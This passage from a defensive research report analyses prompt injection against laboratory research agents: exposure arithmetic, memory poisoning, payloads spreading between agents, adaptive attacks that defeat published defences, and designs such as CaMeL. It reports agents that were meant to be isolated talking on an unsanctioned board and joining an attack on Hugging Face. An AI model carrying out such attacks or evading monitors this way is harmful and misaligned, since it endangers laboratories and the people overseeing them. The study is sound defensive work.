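The formula that section 3 applied to repeated attempts also applies to repeated exposures. If each exposure to a payload succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. With *s* at 0.5%, the rate that Dziemian and colleagues measured against Claude Opus 4.5 (section 3), the chance is 39% after 100 exposures and about 99% after 1,000. These inputs are illustrative. No laboratory appears to have published how many payloads its agents read.

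The exposures are unlikely to be independent. A payload that fails because the model recognises its wording will probably fail the next time too. In the extreme case, each payload either always works or never does. If 0.5% of payloads always work and agents read 200 different ones, the chance that at least one works is about 63%, however often the agents read each one. The truth probably lies between independence and this extreme. For example, 1% of payloads might work half the time and the rest never, which gives the same 0.5% average success rate.

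| Times agents read each of 200 payloads | Total exposures | Every exposure independent | 1% of payloads work half the time | 0.5% of payloads always work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 63% |
| 50 | 10,000 | nearly 100% | 87% | 63% |

The in-between assumption is closest to the Arena's reruns, in which at least half of the attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model succeeded against it again. Under that assumption, the attacker gains a lot from the first few readings of each payload and almost nothing from the next hundred, so writing new payloads helps more than reaching additional readers with old ones.

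A state attacker that has tested its wording beforehand may have a payload that works about half the time (section 3). The chance that such a payload works at least once is 75% after two readings and 99% after seven.

### Thousands of copies of one model

Correlated responses matter most when a laboratory runs thousands of agents on the same model. Suppose 30,000 agents read one payload with an average success rate of 0.5%. If the agents respond independently, about 150 of them obey. If they all respond alike, there is a 99.5% chance that none obeys and a 0.5% chance that all 30,000 do. The expected number is 150 either way, but a laboratory could probably recover from 150 hijacked agents and might not recover from 30,000.

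An attack is also harder to detect when every copy of an agent obeys the injected text, because none is left to report it. When only 150 obey, nearly 30,000 others have read the same text and refused, and any of them might report it.

Real agents fall between these extremes because they have different tasks and read different text. A laboratory could reduce the correlation by running several unrelated models, but this helps least against the strongest payloads, which often also worked on other models in the Arena (section 3).

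### How much work laboratories give to agents

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on the agents it uses internally. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before it runs. In August it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. If all those decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each made one about every 80 seconds on average, day and night.

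Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, on which leading means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI either leads or collaborates closely with people on more than 90% of the work. None of the measured work reached the top level, where no person is involved.

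These figures are Anthropic's measurements of itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because its sample was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. The new index avoids some of those problems by drawing on internal work records such as Slack messages, but Anthropic calls it a prototype. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that Claude matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. The corruption attack in section 2 needs only the first ability, because it alters a setting in an experiment that somebody else chose.

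OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company has built its "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents therefore still have some human supervision, at least on long tasks.

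METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours, and a fix in March had already cut recent models' values by up to 20%. An agent may finish a 16-hour task much faster than a person, and the time horizon doesn't measure how many documents the agent reads. It does suggest how much work a researcher can hand over at once, if failing half the time is acceptable.

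None of these figures gives *n*, the number of exposures, because most documents contain no payload. The census in section 6 found one hidden attack per 3.3 million GitHub items. If 30,000 agents each read ten such items a day, which is a guess, one of them would meet a hidden attack about every 11 days. If each exposure had a 0.5% chance of success, the agents would take more than four years to reach a 50% chance of at least one successful attack. Payloads that strangers scatter at random are therefore a small risk to a laboratory. An attacker who writes a paper on the laboratory's own subject, or joins a project whose package its agents install, could produce more exposures in a day than random payloads would in a year.

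### Longer runs

Users are letting agents run longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, says his job is now to write loops, small programs that keep an agent working until it meets a set condition (quoted in Buntz, 2026). A loop that searches again after each failure can bring the agent back to the same thread several times, which gives more chances to a payload that works only sometimes.

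A long run also lets an attacker break a request into steps. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentLAB* and call the attack task injection. While the agent carries out an ordinary task, such as adding an event to a calendar, the attacker plants a series of texts that lead it to email a stranger. The first text gives the agent a reason to search the inbox, and a later one presents the email as the natural next step. A single instruction to send the email would look unrelated to the task. The attacker had up to five turns and could revise each text after seeing what the agent had done.

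Jiang and colleagues also tried a single payload, a well-known message that tells the agent to do the attacker's task first. It worked against GPT-5.1 in 2.08% of cases, compared with 21.5% for the series. Against GPT-4o, the success rate was 62.5% with the single payload and 79.9% with the series. The rates were similar for Gemini 3 Flash (41.0% and 43.1%), and neither attack worked against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The series succeeded more often when more turns were allowed, reaching about 80% against GPT-4o by the fifth turn.

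Part of the gain probably comes from better writing, since the single payload was old and familiar, whereas a language model with its safety training removed wrote the series for each case. An attacker who has planted a paper also can't rewrite page two after the agent has read page one, though someone controlling a website or replying in a live thread could come close. Still, the simple formula assumes that *s* stays the same from one exposure to the next, and for GPT-5.1 a series of related texts did ten times better than the single one. Long runs also contain the large amounts of ordinary text in which split instructions worked best in tests by Lee and colleagues (section 3).

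In Li and colleagues' AgentCanary test, which let agents use real tools, the most damaging attacks unfolded over many steps or through persistent files and memory. Agents were also especially bad at recognising these attacks.

### What approvals were worth

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says people clicked "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention, a problem it calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are for routine commands that deserve approval.

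The site Hyrax reports that Anthropic had testers review requests that included 1,053 dangerous commands, and that the testers stopped 143 (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as the session went on. Users do reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read a plan more carefully than a single command.

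In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most of these requests, the default for individual and team subscribers. It remains optional for enterprise customers and for those who use the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider.

In the exposure model, a reviewer who stops a share *c* of harmful actions lowers *s* to *s*(1 − *c*). A person who stops 13.6% lowers it from 0.5% to 0.43%, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent exposures is still about 99%. A classifier that stops 89% lowers *s* to 0.055% and the chance to about 42%. The 42% figure assumes that the classifier catches injected commands as often as the ones in the test, and that an attacker hasn't looked for commands it misses. Anthropic designed both the test and the product. Neither a person nor a classifier would do much about the corruption attack in section 2, where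 the agent changes an ordinary setting and runs no dangerous command.

So dropping approvals may remove little protection at the moment of each command. The larger effect is probably on *n*, because a person who has to approve each command can supervise only a few agents, and only while awake. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, though its adopters may have been heavier users anyway. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February, found that new users of Claude Code approved everything in advance in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. A laboratory's own researchers are presumably among the most experienced users.

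### Wider access

Giving an agent more access makes an injected action more likely to take effect, which is the fifth of the six steps, and increases the damage from each successful attack. It doesn't make the model more likely to obey the injected instructions.

An agent's access tends to grow because restricting it takes work. A sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the machine, is safe but needs new configuration for each new capability, as Anthropic acknowledges. A researcher whose agent stalls overnight on a missing permission will be tempted to grant broad permissions.

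More tools also give an attacker more harmless-looking steps to combine. In another of Jiang and colleagues' tests, the attacker split a harmful task into tool calls that each looked innocent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the whole task in 73.3% of cases, compared with 27.2% when the attacker openly tried to persuade it. The attacker in both tests was the user, whose requests an agent is supposed to follow, so the rates don't apply to planted text. But a series of planted texts would create the same difficulty for the model, because no single step would look wrong.

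A direct test of how access affects exposure would vary only the agent's permissions and keep the model and payload the same. No such test of a research agent seems to exist.

### Memory kept between sessions

An agent without memory loses a payload when its session ends. Many agents now store notes that later sessions read, and a payload that gets into those notes can act long after anyone last opened the source document. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the attack into three steps, all of which must happen: the agent writes the attacker's information to memory, a later session retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. The stored note need not repeat the payload word for word, since the program that writes memories often summarises.

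Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested a delayed attack on a simulated email assistant. The assistant read one email from the attacker and stored part of it in memory. After up to 100 ordinary sessions, the user asked about something private, such as taxes or an illness. The stored text contained an instruction to send that message to the attacker. The researchers used an automatic search to refine each email against a copy of the assistant for up to 40 rounds, then measured success on conversations not used in the search.

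| How the assistant remembers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, using emails tuned on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| A list of facts that it reads at every turn | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Short facts that a second model extracts and stores | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| A searchable archive of past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| As much past conversation as fits in the input | 100% | 60% | 35% |

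These rates were measured after 100 sessions, without defences. The attack on Gemini worked about as well after 100 sessions as it did immediately. The results varied with the order of the ordinary sessions. In 20 reruns with the full conversation history, 14 reached 100% and the other six were much lower.

Das and colleagues think that when a payload from an email is stored in memory, it persists and the model also trusts it more. Developers train models to distrust what tools return, but the program places stored memories among the standing instructions, which models trust most. Jiang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their tests, task injection never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 38.8% of attacks that planted false user preferences in its memory did.

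The exposure model needs an extra factor when an agent can store a payload for later sessions. Let *w* be the chance that the agent stores the payload and *r* the chance that any one later session retrieves the stored payload and acts on it. After *m* later sessions, the chance of at least one success is *w*(1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*), if the sessions are independent. With invented values of 10% for *w* and 5% for *r*, the chance is 0.5% after one later session, the same as before, but nearly 10% after 100. Reading a document once can therefore give the attack 100 chances to succeed, even if the laboratory's agents never visit the source again.

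It is doubtful that these rates would hold in a laboratory. The Trojan Hippo attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions, memory design and tools. An outsider can discover these for a popular product but not for an in-house system. Earlier studies made the attack even easier. One claimed success rates above 70% on most datasets, but under conditions that *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes as largely idealised. The newer *MemoryDojo* (2026) is also limited to sandboxed tasks and synthetic histories. Security researchers have poisoned the memory of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the attack works outside simulations, but those demonstrations do not include success rates.

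Research agents keep notes on which package versions conflict, which settings crash and which methods have already failed. A false note that a method has failed would be especially useful to an attacker, because later agents would not try the method and there would be no failed experiment for anyone to notice. No published study seems to have tested this kind of memory poisoning on an agent that runs machine-learning experiments.

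### Agents that read each other's output

A laboratory that runs many agents on one problem wants them to share what they learn. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine Anthropic research agents that worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours and posted findings to a common forum. Each agent reads text that another agent wrote after reading outside documents, so an instruction from the internet can reach an agent that has no internet access.

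Researchers have shown in test networks that planted instructions can copy themselves. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes one payload that spread through direct messages between models, and another that spread between email assistants, which stored incoming mail and drew on it when writing to other people. The paper itself studies assistants that never talk to each other, where the payload travels in the files their users share. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that spread between agents only through their messages.

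*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines agents that wake on a schedule and automatically load certain files, so they reread any payload in those files without being asked. It concludes that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems. Conventional security focuses on who can change a file, because a file does nothing when a program reads it. But an agent may follow instructions in a file it reads.

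Injections that pass between agents can be modeled like a spreading disease. If *k* agents read each compromised agent's notes, and each reader has a chance *t* of being taken over, each compromised agent leads to *kt* more on average. With 100 readers and *t* at 0.5%, *kt* is 0.5, and an outbreak reaches about two agents on average before it ends. With *t* at 2%, *kt* is 2, and the payload can keep spreading until few agents remain that it could take over.

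The 0.5% is almost certainly too low for *t* when the agents run the same model, because a payload that has taken over one copy is known to work on that model. If its wording stayed the same, the Arena's reruns suggest that it might take over another copy about half the time, so 100 readers would mean about 50 new victims. Some models also believe other agents too readily, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the message-board test (section 3). The rate could be lower because agents have different tasks, and because they summarise and reword what they pass on, which can blunt a carefully tuned payload. GPT-6 Astra also resisted the message board completely.

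An operator may not know that its agents are communicating. According to METR's August investigation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board in July 2026, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused some of its training, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. No outsider planted instructions in that case, but it shows how fast text can travel among agents that run side by side.

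### What could keep the risk from growing

The best argument for optimism is that *s* is falling. When *s* is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on the product *ns*, so if exposures rise tenfold while the success rate falls tenfold, that chance stays about the same. In Gray Swan's test, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell about threefold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra (section 3), while the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose more than 26-fold in six months. A threefold improvement may therefore not be enough, but the comparison doesn't show that *n* is growing faster than *s* is falling, because the share of work isn't a count of exposures and much of that work probably involves only the company's own code.

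Falling averages also hide differences between payloads. If a new model resists all the weak payloads but one strong one still works, the average looks excellent, yet a state that has the strong one can attack as well as before. Nobody has published how often a payload that works on one research agent also works on another with a different task, and readers would need that rate to tell which column of the table above is closest to the truth.

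Running more agents also gives more chances to catch a payload. In the replay described in section 6, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the injection in 12 of 43 attacks. If each reading had that chance independently, ten readings would expose a payload about 96% of the time. In section 2's formula *s*/(*s* + *d*), *d* is the chance of discovery per exposure, and a *d* this large makes an untested payload a poor choice for a patient attacker. But warnings are correlated for the same reason successes are, and Claude Opus 5.5 named none of the 43 injections.

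Someone also has to act on the warnings, and few cases reach a person. Anthropic's second monitor, which reviews work after the fact, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to people, or about one for every 4.5 million agent decisions. That may be enough if the automated stages choose the cases well. Mint's account doesn't show how many of the blocked actions or escalated cases involved planted instructions, if any did, or how many such cases the monitors missed.

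Finally, a laboratory can reduce an agent's access as it reduces supervision. An agent that runs all night without approvals does not also need the credentials for the main repository. Cutting access lowers the damage from a successful injection, and it also lowers *s* when the payload needs a permission the agent no longer has. Keeping outside text away from privileged agents lowers *n*. Anyone using the formula to estimate a laboratory's risk would have to guess all three values, since no laboratory has published how many outside documents its privileged agents read or what those agents are allowed to do.

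## Defences, how they have been tested and what they cost a research agent

A laboratory can try to make a model ignore planted instructions by training it, warning it or filtering what it reads. It can also accept that the model will sometimes obey them, and limit what it can do when that happens. Each defence takes something away from a research agent, which may need the open web, a machine that runs code and the laboratory's private code within a single task.

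### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The operator's standing instructions come first and the user's requests second, while text that a tool returns has no authority. OpenAI researchers described this as an instruction hierarchy in 2024. Developers build conversations in which a lower-ranking text contradicts a higher-ranking one, and train the model to follow the higher-ranking one.

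Developers then add new attacks as they find them, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red (section 3). OpenAI also retrained the agent in its Atlas browser after automated testing found a new class of injections. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring.

Training leaves the agent all its tools, so it restricts research less than the other defences do. It can't settle every case, though, because researchers often want an agent to follow a document's instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send the finished report to some address. The request is just part of the text if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user wants the agent to carry out the document's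 instructions, as a researcher does when asking it to reproduce a paper. Ranking instructions by source can't separate the genuine setup steps in a README from a planted one (section 4).

Operators who can't train a model can put a warning in its prompt. Ying and colleagues tried nine such defences against the payloads described in section 3. Without a defence, 19 of 315 attempts succeeded. One succeeded when the prompt included a warning with examples, and one when it stated which instructions take priority. Ten succeeded when the user's request was repeated after the outside text, a defence known as sandwiching. The payloads stayed the same, so these results show how the warnings perform against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

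### Filters and detectors

A filter inspects outside text before the agent reads it and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Ying and colleagues tested three very simple filters on 315 doctored files and 315 harmless ones. A search for known attack phrases caught none of the doctored files. A rule that flagged anything over 2,000 characters caught 35, and a rule that flagged highly repetitive text caught 56. None flagged a harmless file, but the length rule would flag nearly every research paper.

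Better filters use a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Chang and colleagues point out that such a filter may miss an attack written in a language or an encoding that the agent can process but the filter can't. It may also miss an attack split across documents, like the instructions in section 3, if it checks each document separately.

For research, the main drawback of filters is false alarms, and not only on datasets (section 2). If a laboratory studies AI security, its filter would block the papers it most needs, because they quote payloads. The laboratory could have an agent without credentials read whatever the filter blocks, but somebody would have to set that up and maintain it.

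### Removing text that people can't see

Software can delete hidden text without judging what it means. When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments from the 43 attacks in their census, none of the five models carried out an attack, including the one that had obeyed eight with the comments in place. This was to be expected, since the payloads were in the comments.

They nevertheless advise projects against deleting all hidden text. They found one platform that removes every HTML comment before its agent reads anything, which removes projects' own notes to their agents along with the attacks. They recommend filtering by author, so that a project deletes only the hidden text that outsiders add. The project also has to recognise hidden lines from its own templates (section 6). If a hidden note grants permission, the agent should check who posted it, though a visible label that only maintainers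 can set is safer.

This is good advice for a laboratory's triage agents but less useful for its research agents, which mostly read other people's projects. The owner of such a project may be the attacker, so a filter that trusts the owner lets the payload through. A research agent also has little use for another project's notes to its bots. The laboratory can therefore delete hidden comments from outside pages and from the LaTeX source of papers, and lose only an occasional useful comment. This does not remove visible payloads, such as the planted setup steps in section 4.

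### What happens when the attacker adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two mainly targeted jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers from the model.

The researchers adapted their attack to each defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed a payload, ran it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write the next payload. In one version, a language model kept rewriting the most successful payloads. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

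| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text so that the model can tell sources apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter what the model reads or writes | Above 90% for each |
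| PIGuard | Filters what the model reads or writes | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

The first two defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, about the rate that Ying and colleagues measured for spotlighting a year later. MetaSecAlign had reported a rate of 2%. Against StruQ, another trained defence, the adaptive attack succeeded in every case. It often imitated the operator's instructions, which would be expected to work if models judge the source of text by how it sounds (section 1).

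The MELON defence runs the agent twice, once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise. If both runs take the same action, the outside text probably caused it. The adaptive attack, which used knowledge of this method, found payloads that triggered an action only in the normal run, so there was no match to detect.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

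Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. Their own attacks had plenty of computing power and, for the filters, were told how confident the filter was after each attempt. An outsider attacking a laboratory gets no such feedback. But anyone can download several of these filters and practise on them in private, so a state could get the same feedback if the laboratory used one of them. Five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL, a different type of defence that they did not attack in this study.

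Models have improved since then, and some developers now test them against attackers that adapt. One such attacker failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios (section 3). That attacker was automated, however, and human attackers did better than automated search in the comparison by Nasr and colleagues. Data injection can also get past defences designed to stop planted instructions (section 3).

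Benchmarks can miss other attacks too. Chang and colleagues sorted the cases in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the payload is visible and whether it waits for some condition. Together, the benchmarks left 13% of the possible pairs of properties uncovered. When they varied 40 existing cases to fill such gaps, some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed.

### Whether the problem can be solved

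OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it with scams (Fortune, 2025). In the same post, quoted by Gizmodo, the company was optimistic that finding and fixing new attacks quickly could keep reducing the risk. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by a plausible story. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are poorly suited to catching such attacks.

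David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and he distrusts any product whose maker claims it can stop prompt injection. He also advises developers to log what the model reads and does, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed tool calls may reveal the attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not be a suitable use for a language model.

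Other governments give similar warnings about agents. In May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on adopting agents carefully (CISA, 2026). The risks listed in CISA's announcement include privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains more access than the system was meant to give.

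### CaMeL and designs like it

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known attempt to build the kind of safeguard that David C recommends. It extends Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that chooses actions and never sees outside text, and one that reads outside text and can't act. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a researcher asks a CaMeL agent to find a paper's recommended learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes a model), put it in a configuration file and start a test job.

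1. The planner, a model that sees the request and a description of the tools, writes a short program. The program fetches the paper, asks a second model for the learning rate, saves the answer in the file and starts the job.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the paper and stores the text without showing it to the planner.
3. The second model reads the paper and returns a number. If the paper contains an instruction to upload the private repository, this model has no tool with which to do it.
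4. The interpreter labels the number with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and the labels on its inputs and then allows or refuses it. A policy might accept a learning rate from a paper but refuse an email address from one.

The planted instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing the program before the agent opened the paper. The attacker can still influence the number. If the program contains a choice, such as starting a larger job when the paper reports a big gain, the attacker can also influence that choice.

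Agents finish fewer tasks under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested this on 112 multi-step professional tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among four specialists. Putting every agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes code to handle results it never receives.

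A research agent would probably lose more. Debugging a training run means reading an error, guessing the cause and trying something else. Under CaMeL, the planner, the model that chooses the next action, doesn't read the error. A laboratory could let the planner read the laboratory's own logs, but outside packages also write to those logs, so they could contain an injection. CaMeL suits jobs whose steps a person could list beforehand, such as running a standard set of evaluations on a new model.

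CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches each tool call, so a plan may run for hours before a missing approval stops it. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before anything runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as "no large job starts without approval". If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can then repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

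*Prompt Injection 2.0*, a 2025 overview, praises CaMeL's design but notes that the designers concede some side channels remain. These are indirect ways for secrets to leak, for example through whether or when a program makes a request. Chang and colleagues describe a more ordinary gap in defences that track sources. A rule planted in an agent's memory (section 7) may come back labelled as trusted guidance. The same could happen through a laboratory's private repository if one agent copies a method from a paper into it and another agent later reads the file as the laboratory's own work.

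Chu, who surveyed 116 papers up to April 2026, argues more generally that a safeguard on one part of an agent can't detect an attack on another part. Chu sorted the papers by part of the agent and by how long the attack takes, and found no published defence for seven of the 28 combinations. One person did the sorting, so the exact count is uncertain.

### Taking access away

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its current task needs. David C quotes a strict version that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this version, when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that has opened a stranger's preprint should therefore have no access to the laboratory, because the stranger has none.

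A looser rule, based on Willison's "lethal trifecta" (section 5), is to remove any one of the three conditions. This blocks data theft, but a research agent needs all three at some point.

| What the laboratory removes | What the agent can still do | What the research loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Survey the literature and test public code | The agent can't try an idea on the laboratory's own models |
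| Untrusted content | Work on the private code and run jobs | The agent can't read a new paper, or a thread about the error it has just hit |
| Outside communication | Read stored copies of papers and packages beside the private code | The agent has no live search, and the copies go out of date |

Cutting off an agent's outside communication probably hinders a laboratory's work less than any other defence, because the laboratory can download papers and packages in bulk beforehand. The block must also cover searches and page requests (section 4). Allowing only well-known sites helps less than it seems, because attackers can still send stolen data out through GitHub (section 5).

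Cutting off communication does nothing, however, against attacks that corrupt experiments, because those need no outside connection (section 5).

Nakibly and Babo add rules for agents that read issues. The agent should hold no secrets, have no shell it doesn't need, and have no permission to change code if its job is to apply labels. Its verdict alone should never open a security gate, because an outsider can influence it. These rules barely limit a triage agent, but a research agent needs a shell and often needs to change code.

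Anthropic's automated monitor for its internal agents (section 7) checks their actions, so it could catch a strange upload whatever text had prompted it, and the agents keep their access. But an injected change to an ordinary training setting would look normal.

### A reading agent and a running agent

A laboratory can get some of the benefit of least privilege by dividing the work between agents. For example, one agent with no credentials could read papers, repositories and forums, then pass notes to a second agent that can edit the private repository and start cluster jobs but can't open the web. The notes might be free text, or a form with fixed fields for the paper's title, its link, the method's name and a few numerical settings. The table shows what would happen to the attacks from earlier sections.

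| Planted material | Notes in free text | Notes with fixed fields only |
|---|---|---|
| A README asks the agent to send out its passwords | Fails, because the reader has none | Fails |
| A paper tells the agent to upload the private code | May pass, if the reader copies the instruction into its notes | Fails, provided no field has room for a sentence |
| A forum reply recommends a setting that spoils training | Passes | Passes, unless the value is outside an allowed range |
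| A repository offers code with a hidden flaw | Passes, if the notes include the code | Fails, but so does honest code |
| A paper reports a false result | Passes | Passes |

The split works best against data theft. The reader can't leak a password or private file that it never had, though a payload could still get it to send out what the laboratory asked it to look up.

Free-text notes are the weak point, because the running agent receives them from another agent and models can accept other agents' claims too readily (section 3). Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this failure with three agents that each ran under CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. Neither that agent nor the coordinator changed its plan, but the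 coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's words and added the email to its plan.

They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any group of two or more such agents can fail in this way if one of its tools returns untrusted text. The failure was rare in their tests, which ran 949 attacks from a fixed benchmark on each of five models. With each agent under CaMeL, 0.5% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 0.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 36.1% and 24.6% without it. No attack succeeded against the other three models, and every successful attack went through another agent's request.

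The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits messages between agents into two channels. The requesting agent writes an instruction in one, such as "send the attached message to the attached recipient", and puts everything that came from a tool in the other, as variables that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the same attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL. In the test with 112 tasks, it lowered the task success rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

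In the laboratory, multi-CaMeL would let the running agent use a learning rate from a paper without reading any of the paper's text. But a new optimiser is an algorithm, which a person or agent has to understand before writing it into the private code. If the running agent reads a description, it is again exposed to injected instructions. If it receives finished code, it has to run an untrusted program with access to the cluster. The laboratory could first run the code in a sealed environment with public data and no credentials, and let only the measured scores out. That would protect the passwords and show whether the method works on that data. A subtle flaw could still get into the private code, so a person would have to review the code or rewrite the method from scratch.

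The split doesn't protect against the false paper. The reader accurately reports the paper's wrong claim, and the running agent is even less able to notice the error, since it can't open the paper or look for others that disagree. The notes could record where each claim came from and how many independent groups support it, much as the audit procedure in section 4 did for datasets. The laboratory can also run its own test of a method that matters.

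The split is most awkward when a job fails. The running agent can't search the web for the error, so it has to pass the error message back to the reader. That message may contain file names, settings and pieces of private code, and the reader is both connected to the web and the agent most likely to have read a payload. The laboratory then has to filter the notes in both directions or have a person relay the question. If jobs fail several times a day, researchers will be tempted to give one agent both kinds of access again.
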